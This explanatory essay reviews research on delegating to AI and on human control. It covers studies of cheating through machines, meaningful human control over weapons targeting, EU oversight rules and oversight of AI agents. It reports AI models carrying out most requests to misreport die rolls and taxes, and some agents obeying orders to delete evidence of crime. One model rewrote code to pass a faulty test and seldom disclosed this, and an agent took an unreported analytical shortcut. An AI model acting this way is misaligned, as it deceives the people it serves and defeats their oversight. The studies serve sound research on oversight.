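People may also forget failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to describe one from memory, only 36 gave a specific example that counted. After reading descriptions of 23 types of failure, participants reported having experienced every type, though the descriptions may have led some to report failures they had not experienced. If people forget failures, a failure may correct their sense of control only temporarily.

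The changes people make may matter more than whether they keep delegating. Asked what they would do differently in the longer term, survey participants who had experienced the failure in question most often said they would change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the changes they described. One participant now spells out the limits of each task, but also checks every change before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary. Participants were more inclined to restrict an agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority. Overall, though, people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest this than those who had experienced one.

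Rewriting an instruction is quick and often works, so experienced users may be sensible to do it. But it can also restore their confidence even though the new instruction won't limit the agent if the agent loses or misreads it.

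## Vague goals and cheating by delegation

People who rewrite an agent's instructions after a failure are trying to spell out what they want, but at other times they may prefer to leave it unsaid. If the Lisbon trip fell through, the woman could tell her AI agent to get back as much of her money as possible. If the agent then falsely told the airline that she was ill, she would get her refund without asking anyone to lie.

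*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can ask for it indirectly.

### Four ways to report a die roll

The main task was a standard test of honesty. Participants watched a die roll on their screens and reported the number, earning one US cent for each point they reported, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

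In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four conditions. In one, people reported the rolls themselves, and in the other three, they instructed a simple program that reported for them. The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that participants in those three conditions could choose between delegating and reporting the rolls themselves.

| Condition | What participants did | People in study 1 | People in study 2 | Honest in each study |
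|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting oneself | Entered each number | 152 | 205 | About 95% |
| Writing rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | 142 | 104 | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated or always six | 150 | 103 | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | Turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 153 | 99 | About 15% |

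The study 2 figures for the three delegation conditions cover only people who chose to delegate. They cheated about as often as people in study 1, who had no choice. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered. So people do not seem to have chosen the dial in order to cheat, although most of those who used it did cheat.

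The 15% figure is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. For people choosing among three sets of training data, random choice would have given 33%. Köbis and colleagues also compared the sizes of the reported numbers, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, describes a later experiment with the same dial, in which 31% of people chose the setting for maximum profit and 11% chose the one for accuracy. Random choice would have given about 14% for each.

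The drop from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers, because someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" is lying as explicitly as someone who misreports the roll themselves. One possible reason is that the person writing the rule states the lie only once, while someone reporting their own rolls has to decide to lie again each time.

In other experiments too, people behaved worse when they acted through a machine, even when it had nothing to decide. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes a game in which people divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35% had ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this took much longer, and they gave away less than those who did it themselves. Because they had chosen to use ChatGPT, they might have given less anyway, but people with a more generous disposition were more likely to choose it.

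Delegation does not always have this effect. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six contributed to a shared fund over ten rounds. If a group missed its target, its members had a 90% chance of losing the money they had kept. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when they chose a program to play for them. That is too few groups to establish that delegation helped. Selfishness was also risky in this game, whereas nobody in the die-roll task lost anything by cheating.

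### Profiting without saying so

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by people's discomfort with seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. Many will give up a small profit to avoid it. A vague goal reduces this discomfort because the person never has to state, even to herself, what she wants the machine to do. In *Tempted to cheat*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

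Research that doesn't involve machines supports the idea. Agne Kajackaite, an economist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American in *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* that lying damages people's self-image, and that nudging someone else towards a lie may damage it less. Delegating can also protect people from others' judgement. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher let people choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or hand the choice to someone else. They used punishments to measure whom participants held responsible, and found that handing over the choice shifted responsibility.

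If the account is right, participants felt they had less agency over the false reports than they did, which is the reverse of an illusion of control. A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" was certain to get ten sixes. At the middle settings, the program picked at random which numbers to change, but the dial still fixed their total. Participants therefore had nearly complete control over their bonuses, and a reduced sense of agency would have benefited them. The commanders in Caspar and colleagues' shock experiments may also have had a reduced sense of agency, but it had no such obvious benefit for them.

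However, deniability doesn't require any change in how people feel. A participant could know that she had asked for false reports and be glad that she didn't have to say so. The experiments measured what people requested, and she could make the same request as someone who felt that the program had done the cheating. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants at the end how much control they had had and how responsible and guilty they felt. These questions were exploratory, and the researchers found no clear interpretation of the answers about moral emotions.

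A direct test would offer two groups the same seven possible totals and preview the reports each total would produce. One group would choose a total with the dial, and the other would select a sentence such as "report false numbers that add up to 52". Before seeing the result, participants would rate how much they had controlled the total and, separately, how far they had caused any false reports. Both groups would have the same actual control, so lower ratings in the dial group would show that a vague request weakens the judgement of agency. If people with the dial cheated more but gave the same ratings, they would merely have valued not having to ask for false reports explicitly.

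Participants who cheated might also give low ratings as an excuse. The researchers could check for this by assigning some participants a setting at random and asking them the same questions.

### What the labels suggested

Perhaps the dial increased cheating because participants took it as permission. Someone who finds "maximize profit" among the settings in a paid experiment may reasonably conclude that the researchers don't mind if she uses it. She would then not need to deceive herself, because she would not think she was doing anything wrong.

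Köbis and colleagues repeated the dial condition with the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" and got much the same results, so the effect did not depend on the original wording. But the new labels still present profit as an ordinary goal, so the check does not rule out the permission explanation.

Engelmann and colleagues tested both explanations with 788 people. Half could preview the numbers the program would report at each setting. Separately, half saw the labels "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" in place of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The average settings, on a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (ten sixes), were as follows.

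| What Engelmann and colleagues varied | Average setting |
|---|---|
| Without the preview | 4.09 |
| With the preview | 4.28 |
| "Accuracy" and "profit" labels | 4.80 |
| "Honesty" and "cheating" labels | 3.56 |

The preview made no significant difference to how much cheating participants asked for, even though it helped them predict their payoffs more accurately. Participants tried about seven or eight settings on average with the preview, compared with about three without it.

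This counts against the idea that people cheat because they can avoid knowing what the machine will do, though they may still do so because they don't have to say what they want. A participant who had studied the preview knew that the program would report false numbers, but under the original labels she could still call this profit.

Cheating fell when the labels changed from "accuracy" and "profit" to "honesty" and "cheating". The most common choice moved from the maximum setting to complete honesty, which 30% of people chose. This fits both explanations, since people who see the label "cheating" have to name what they are doing and are also reminded that it is wrong. Participants' own answers lean towards the permission explanation, because under the profit label they considered a high setting more acceptable and felt they had been more honest. Their guilt was low under both sets of labels.

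Permission probably doesn't explain all of the cheating. Even with "cheating" written on the dial, 70% of people chose a setting other than complete honesty, and 20% chose the maximum. In the studies by Köbis and colleagues, only about 5% cheated when they reported the rolls themselves. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments and the dial had six dishonest settings.

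Uncertainty may matter more when it is about whether cheating will be caught. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), a machine checked people's reports. Among those who knew its rules, 9.7% cheated as much as they could, compared with 47.4% of those who did not. Each group had only about 40 people, and the uncertainty was about how the machine would check their reports rather than what it would do on their behalf.

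### Requests in people's own words

Most people now instruct AI models in ordinary language, which can be as vague as a dial setting. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write two sets of instructions for reporting the die rolls, one for a person and one for an AI chatbot. Some instructions were explicit. In a later version of the experiment, which was about tax, one participant wrote "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Scientific American also quotes a hint from the die-roll task: "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

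Participants then said which number they had wanted the person or the chatbot to report for each roll. By this measure, about a quarter of the instructions were requests to cheat, with no clear difference between those written for people and those written for the chatbot (p = .12). This complicates the moral-cost account, because participants were free to be vague but requested cheating about as often as those who had to write exact rules, and far less often than those who used the dial. One reason may be that participants writing instructions had to put what they wanted into their own words, whereas the dial supplied the phrase "maximize profit".

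Independent readers thought that 40% of the instructions were requests to cheat. They may have read too much into innocent wording, or some writers may have hinted at cheating and then denied that they meant it. The second explanation would fit plausible deniability, but the data are not enough to distinguish it from the first.

In the tax version, 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, and 35% of the declared income went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%. This difference was statistically significant but small.

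People and AI models differed much more in their compliance than in the requests they received. The researchers gave the die-roll instructions to AI models and to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted. Across the two tasks, people complied with roughly 25–40% of the requests for full cheating. The models complied with about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. In the die-roll task, the gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for the chatbot and gave the models those written for people.

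A human assistant who refuses to cheat also makes it harder for the person giving the order to avoid thinking about it. The models usually didn't refuse. Köbis and colleagues tried six warnings to make them refuse more often, and the most effective was a sentence at the end of the user's request that explicitly prohibited misreporting. Someone who wants to cheat would be unlikely to add that sentence, and a company would need a different one for every task.

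After trying all three ways of reporting, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. Most of those who had cheated said the same. Köbis and colleagues therefore recommend always giving people the option not to delegate.

### Newer models

These experiments used 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Nobody appears to have repeated the die-roll task with newer models, but two studies from 2026 tested related behaviour.

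In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a company's chief executive told AI agents to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused in all ten runs. DeepSeek v3.2 refused only once, and GLM 4.7 never did. A model that refuses to cover up a crime may still cheat for a few cents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused the chief executive every time, although it had complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task.

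*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines cheating that nobody requested. The researchers gave models coding tasks with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts by rewriting its solution to satisfy the test, and clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of those 103.

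With a model like that, a vague request can lead to cheating that the user neither wanted nor knows about. She could truthfully deny any intent to cheat, but the record of her request might look the same as that of someone who had hoped the model would cheat. Rahwan similarly says in the interview that the instruction to "maximize my profit" could be an innocent goal or a veiled order to cheat. An investigator with only the log could not tell which it was.

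## Whether meaningful human control requires a feeling of control

When a machine causes harm that nobody intended, it can be hard to find a person who deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and meaningful human control is a standard meant to prevent it. Philosophers disagree about whether the standard also requires the people in charge to feel responsible or in control.

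### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. For ordinary machines, this means that an operator who follows the manual is responsible for the result, because she knows what the machine will do. If the machine does something the manual rules out, the manufacturer is responsible.

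Machines that learn don't fit this rule, because they keep changing after they leave the factory. A vehicle on Mars, for example, might learn from its own camera which ground is easy to cross, and then drive into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sound learning method but could not foresee what the vehicle would learn. Machines that learn by trial and error also inevitably make some errors, so a mistake does not prove that anyone built them badly. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to take responsibility for them.

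In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies this argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people. The commander who sent it accepted a risk, as she would when firing artillery, but the aircraft, unlike a shell, chooses its target. The more it really chooses, the less fair it is to punish her for its choice. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense either, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes an army owes it to the people it kills to ensure that someone can answer for their deaths, so he considers it wrong to use such weapons.

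He thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would help only for a time, because armies will be tempted to drop the requirement as fighting gets faster. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to identify which aircraft on her screen are hostile.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can remain in control of a machine without directing each of its actions. They adapt a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose phobia stops her from going outside to help a stranger fails the first requirement, and someone brainwashed into acting fails the second.

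For machines, the first requirement becomes the tracking condition. The system must respond to humans' relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. This depends on what the system would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was always right, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that has hit only soldiers does not meet the condition if it would still have fired had children been there.

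The second requirement becomes the tracing condition. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The same person has to meet both parts. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, there is still a responsibility gap.

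That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but he is still responsible because he decided to drink. But being present is not enough if a person merely presses a button whenever a light comes on.

A person can meet both conditions and still act wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both, because the weapon does what she wants and she understands what she is doing. She is clearly to blame because she is in control.

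### An officer who approves targets

An officer who must approve each target that software nominates might have several hours to read the intelligence behind a nomination, or 20 seconds.

Press reports about the war in Gaza illustrate the second possibility. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* summarises accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers, who said a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people for assassination. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that the source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. Fortune (2024) reports that the military had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

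The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement reproduced by AI Incident Database, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine targets independently. A spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) said that an intelligence officer and a field commander had to approve every target. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the military's systems. Both accounts may be partly true, since the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they said happened in practice. Two people could meet the approval requirement while spending only 20 seconds each on a target.

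| | Several hours per target | 20 seconds per target |
|---|---|---|
| What could change the officer's decision | Evidence that the target is not a fighter, or that civilians are nearby | Little beyond the target's sex |
| Tracking | Her checks can make the strike depend on the relevant facts | The software and any earlier checks have to do this almost alone |
| Tracing | Leads to her, if she knows the software's limits and her own responsibility | Leads mainly to whoever set the pace |

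Suppose the software has confused a fighter with a teacher of the same name. The officer with 20 seconds would approve a strike on either man, so her approval does nothing to protect the teacher. The process as a whole could still meet the tracking condition if someone else reliably caught such mistakes, because the condition doesn't require the checks to be hers. It also leaves open whose reasons count. If military leaders are willing to kill some people by mistake to strike faster, the process may be fully responsive to their reasons.

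The officer may know that the software makes mistakes and that people will blame her for them, but she cannot find the mistake in this case. Whoever allowed her only 20 seconds had time to consider the consequences, as the driver did before he started drinking. Blaming the officer alone would make her a moral crumple zone, but she may still share the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and she could see that this one did not.

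The US war against Iran has raised similar questions. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A military spokesman said that AI tools "assist human experts in a rigorous process". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total had reached 13,000 after a month. It also cites former officials' concern that people may be unable to keep up with the software. These totals do not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked in parallel and may have vetted some targets before the war.

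Palantir, which makes the targeting software, has made a more specific claim. In an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), its chief technology officer said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months. This time, he said, one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At that rate, even someone working day and night would have had about ten minutes per target. But he was promoting his company's product, and his figures are for planning strikes, not approving them.

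Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes US defence secretary Pete Hegseth as saying "humans make decisions". That would be true of the officer whether she had hours or seconds. Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in making those decisions. Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI contributed to a strike on an Iranian school that, according to Iranian state media, killed at least 168 children. To answer them, the military would have to explain what people checked as well as who approved the strike.

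### Feeling responsible and being responsible

None of these reports measured how much control officers felt. The officer presses the same button whether she has 20 seconds or several hours, so she might feel equally in control in both cases.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a reason to think that an officer's feelings matter. Their definition of tracing mentions only understanding, but they add that even strict legal duties may not keep a weapon under control if its commanders do not see its actions as their own. Tracing is supposed to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, and to identify someone to blame afterwards. An officer who sees the strikes as the software's doing has less reason to question one. This is the moral version of the worry that automation leaves operators out of the loop. It also fits the link Caspar and colleagues found between feeling responsible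 and ordering fewer electric shocks, though ordering fewer shocks may have made people feel more responsible.

This argument supports recognising one's responsibility more than it supports feeling in control. Drivers in the simulator study by George and colleagues felt highly responsible even in the mode where they reported less control. An officer can likewise accept that she must answer for a strike without feeling that she caused it. Fischer and Ravizza also require a person's view of her own influence to rest on appropriate evidence, and an illusion of control doesn't meet that requirement.

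The opposing view is that feelings are irrelevant, because control depends on what a person can do and duty depends on her role. A night nurse is responsible for her patients even if she feels detached from them, and if she is locked out of the ward, feeling responsible does not enable her to help them. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites evidence that people's sense of agency tends to fall when they see an AI system as more of an agent, even if their actual control stays the same. If control depended on the feeling, the officer could lose some control merely because the software began to speak in a human voice.

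Two replies to Sparrow also rely on roles. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Someone who volunteers to take the blame has less reason than Sparrow's commander to call it unfair, but volunteering will not help anyone notice that the software has mistaken one man for another.

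People's roles can determine who is accountable for a strike, but a sense of responsibility may affect whether anyone tries to stop it. That sense would then be useful for oversight without being part of control. For example, an officer who could easily have checked a target but felt too detached to do so still had control, even though they didn't use it.

### Can the sense of agency support the theory?

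In the Radboud University master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) gives the feeling of control a larger role. Tiebosch argues that research on the sense of agency supports the tracking condition, because people feel in control when a system serves their intentions, even if it overrides their commands.

The argument uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale, which ranks reasons by how close they are to an action. When someone locks a door, wanting to lock it is close to the action, while wanting to avoid a burglary is more distant. Under one possible rule, a system follows a person's immediate wish unless that wish conflicts with a more distant goal.

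Tiebosch sees the same pattern in the 2015 dot task by Wen and colleagues. At the longer delays, students felt more in control when software overrode some of their key presses to help them reach their goal. Tiebosch takes this to suggest that people experience control much as the theory defines it.

The autopilot experiment by Berberian and colleagues seems to contradict this, since ratings fell as automation increased. Tiebosch replies that the autopilot took over people's decisions as well as their work. They might have kept more of their sense of agency if it had recommended headings that they could approve, reject or change. Tiebosch also cites a driving study in which automated steering lowered ratings overall but raised them for a participant without a driving licence. Experienced drivers may have had more detailed intentions that the software interfered with, but one person's rating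 is very little evidence.

The reply about the autopilot weakens the original argument. The participants and the software already had the same goal, so if people also need to take part in the decision, their sense of agency depends partly on the direct involvement that the theory was meant to make less necessary. The proposed remedy would not help much in the weapons example, because the officer with 20 seconds can already approve or reject each recommendation.

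If the student's reasons are the ones that count, the dot task may not have met the tracking condition, because the software would not have responded if she had changed her mind about where to go. Its goal matched hers only because the experimenters had given her that goal. Her rating could therefore rise without the software tracking her reasons.

Tiebosch could answer that the experimenters' reasons were the relevant ones, since under the theory a system can follow the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of its user's. If so, the user's feelings are a poor test of tracking. A car that won't exceed the speed limit may meet the tracking condition even if its driver feels thwarted.

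Tiebosch suggests that intentional binding could help assess whether a system is under meaningful human control. Woolford and Suzuki's results count against this, because their students' time estimates did not reflect the students' loss of control to a computer. Even a perfect measure of how much control people feel could not settle the moral question of whether it is fair to hold them responsible.

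### When a feeling of control is a hazard

The dot task can also support the opposite conclusion, that the feeling is dangerous because designers can produce it without giving people control. If regulators accepted high ratings of felt control as proof of meaningful human control, a manufacturer could meet the standard by making its software pleasant and responsive.

An officer who has 20 seconds per target ought to feel that she has little control. That feeling could lead her to ask for more time, refuse to continue or warn her superiors. If she felt in control, she would have less reason to do any of this, and she might later accept blame that belongs to the person who set the pace.

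No experiment has shown that approving targets chosen by software gives people an illusion of control. In the flight simulator, people reported feeling less control when they only engaged a heading that the software had chosen. An officer with several hours per target might make the opposite mistake and feel like a bystander to strikes that she could have prevented.

Her feeling of control, or lack of it, is therefore an unreliable guide to whether she has control. A more direct check would be to plant wrong nominations in a training exercise and count how many she rejects. Anthropic similarly planted a dangerous command in its coding study.

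### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Meaningful human control entered the debate on autonomous weapons as a political demand. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that people, not computers, should "ultimately remain in control of, and thus morally responsible for" decisions about lethal force. Countries have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 member states can block an agreement.

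The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that more than 100 countries wanted a treaty, Russia held up the negotiations, and the United States did not support binding rules. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that Israel also opposed binding rules, and that negotiators spent hours of the final night arguing over a few words.

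Before the conference, Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed to negotiate rules to prevent or limit killing by machines "without human control or accountability", as the Associated Press summarized the proposal. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants countries to ensure that "humans retain control over the use of force".

The choice between "control" and "judgement" could matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote an earlier assessment that favoured "control" and called "judgment" more passive. An officer who looks at a target for only 20 seconds has arguably exercised judgement, however poor, but it is harder to say she controlled the strike. Neither word specifies how much time or information she needs, and neither requires her to feel anything.

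Even a strict rule might not apply to her. The talks concern weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human supervision, whereas the software in this example only proposes targets. Because she approves each one, a government could argue that a treaty on autonomous weapons does not cover the software.

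## Who answers for what the AI did

The European Union's AI Act is more specific than the UN proposals about what people must be able to do when they oversee a machine. Its Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems, so it is unlikely to apply to an AI agent that books holidays. According to National Law Review, high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

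### What the EU requires of human oversight

Suppose an employer uses software that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. In the Act's terms, the company that supplies the software is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the recruiter must be able to:

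- understand what the software can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such software automatically or too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the employer to take, or both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the software, suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights, and keep its logs for at least six months.

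None of this applies yet. The rules for uses such as hiring were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them a few days beforehand. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 requires that a recruiter be able to interpret the AI's rankings and depart from them, so her presence alone would not satisfy it. But it doesn't require anyone to measure how much control she actually has, for example by inserting some wrongly ranked applicants and counting how many she catches. If her employer gives her 20 seconds per applicant, she may have all the powers Article 14 lists but no time to use them. The "necessary support" required by Article 26 could include time, but the article doesn't mention it.

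Some organisations rely on simply having a person in an oversight role. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough to document their oversight.

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the resulting division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little. The testers in Anthropic's coding study could refuse a dangerous command but mostly did not, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of problems with AI agents were more likely to skip close review.

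Article 14 does not require overseers to feel in control or responsible. A recruiter who feels like a bystander can satisfy it if she is able to find and correct the software's mistakes.

### The moral crumple zone

A person formally in charge of a machine may take the blame for failures she could hardly have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator acts as a moral crumple zone by absorbing blame, which protects the technology's reputation at her expense. This happens when there is a responsibility gap, meaning that others can fairly blame nobody, and they blame the nearest person anyway.

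Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), by the originators of the idea, calls the crash of Air France Flight 447 the clearest example. The plane was flying from Brazil to France in 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measured its speed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it handed control to the pilots. The computers, which normally override dangerous commands, also stopped doing so.

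One pilot pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose and slowed the plane until its wings no longer produced enough lift (a stall). Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Later, the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

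The official French investigation listed several causes, including the feedback the pilots received and their training. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish traces the focus on pilots partly to the rules. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, even though computers now do most of the flying. An autopilot also meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has not officially failed, which leaves only the pilot to blame. Elish writes that control has spread across the system but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

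Elish accepts, however, that the pilots on Flight 447 had enough information to react, and the plane was still recoverable more than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Shortly before the crash, one of them exclaimed that they had lost all control. They did have control for part of the flight's last minutes, in that a different movement of the stick would have saved the plane, but the warnings and controls made the right movement hard to find.

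Elish's other main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, fits the definition better. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument directly showed the level of cooling water, so they had to judge it from a tank that stayed full. The first headlines still blamed human error.

Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, lawsuits and press reports blamed its software and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. These few well-known accidents show how a moral crumple zone can form, but not how often one does.

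### Overseeing an AI agent

Users of AI agents risk ending up in the same position, according to *The Oversight Fallacy* by Passi and Singh (published by the research institute Data & Society, July 2026). They describe a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. The agent can make mistakes when it turns the goal into a plan or when it carries out the plan. For the Lisbon trip, it could misread €900 as the budget for the hotel alone, or plan correctly and then book the wrong dates.

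Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent effectively only under four conditions. These conditions overlap with the abilities in Article 14, although that article does not cover most everyday agents.

| Condition | What the user needs | Closest ability in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To understand what the agent can do and how it tends to fail | Understanding the system's capacities and limitations |
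| Observation | To see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its results | Monitoring the system and interpreting its output |
| Control | To limit its tools and data, require confirmation or forbid certain actions | Deciding not to use the system |
| Intervention | To pause, redirect, undo or shut down its work in time | Overriding, reversing or stopping the system |

Their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory shows why observation matters. The laboratory tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Its figures fell within the accepted margin, and the team initially thought it had succeeded.

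When the researchers reviewed the AI's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. With another fly, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer, and someone who checked only the result would not have known that the method was faulty.

The researchers caught this because evaluating the agent was their job. An ordinary user may lack both the expertise and the time. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was the names of two cities, and most people would not read the 7,230-word record to check it.

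Passi and Singh criticize how OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2025. The company told users "you're always in control", explaining that the agent asks permission before taking consequential actions and that they can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop it at any point. Passi and Singh object that this makes users responsible for preventing harm and assumes that putting a person in the loop is enough. Being able to interrupt the agent is of little use to someone who cannot tell what it has done or when to intervene.

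OpenAI's assurance is reasonable if "in control" means able to stop the agent, but misleading if users take it to mean they will know when to stop it. In the fruit-fly task, a request for permission before consequential actions would probably not have helped, because the agent had no obvious reason to treat its way of averaging as consequential. Passi and Singh criticise the announcement's wording but did not test whether it makes users overconfident.

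They want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They want organisations that deploy agents to decide in advance who can halt one, and to give those people time, training and access to the agent's records. These proposals are reasonable given the fieldwork, but nobody has tested whether they help people catch more mistakes.

### Lawyers who sign what AI wrote

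In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing in a civil case is responsible for it under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. This is true whether a person or an AI drafted the filing, and whether or not the lawyer feels like its author.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer who asked a federal court in New York in June 2025 to dismiss a trademark case against his client. Of the 60 cases cited in his brief, 14 did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and a later brief contained one more. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* adds that he attributed the errors to "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms".

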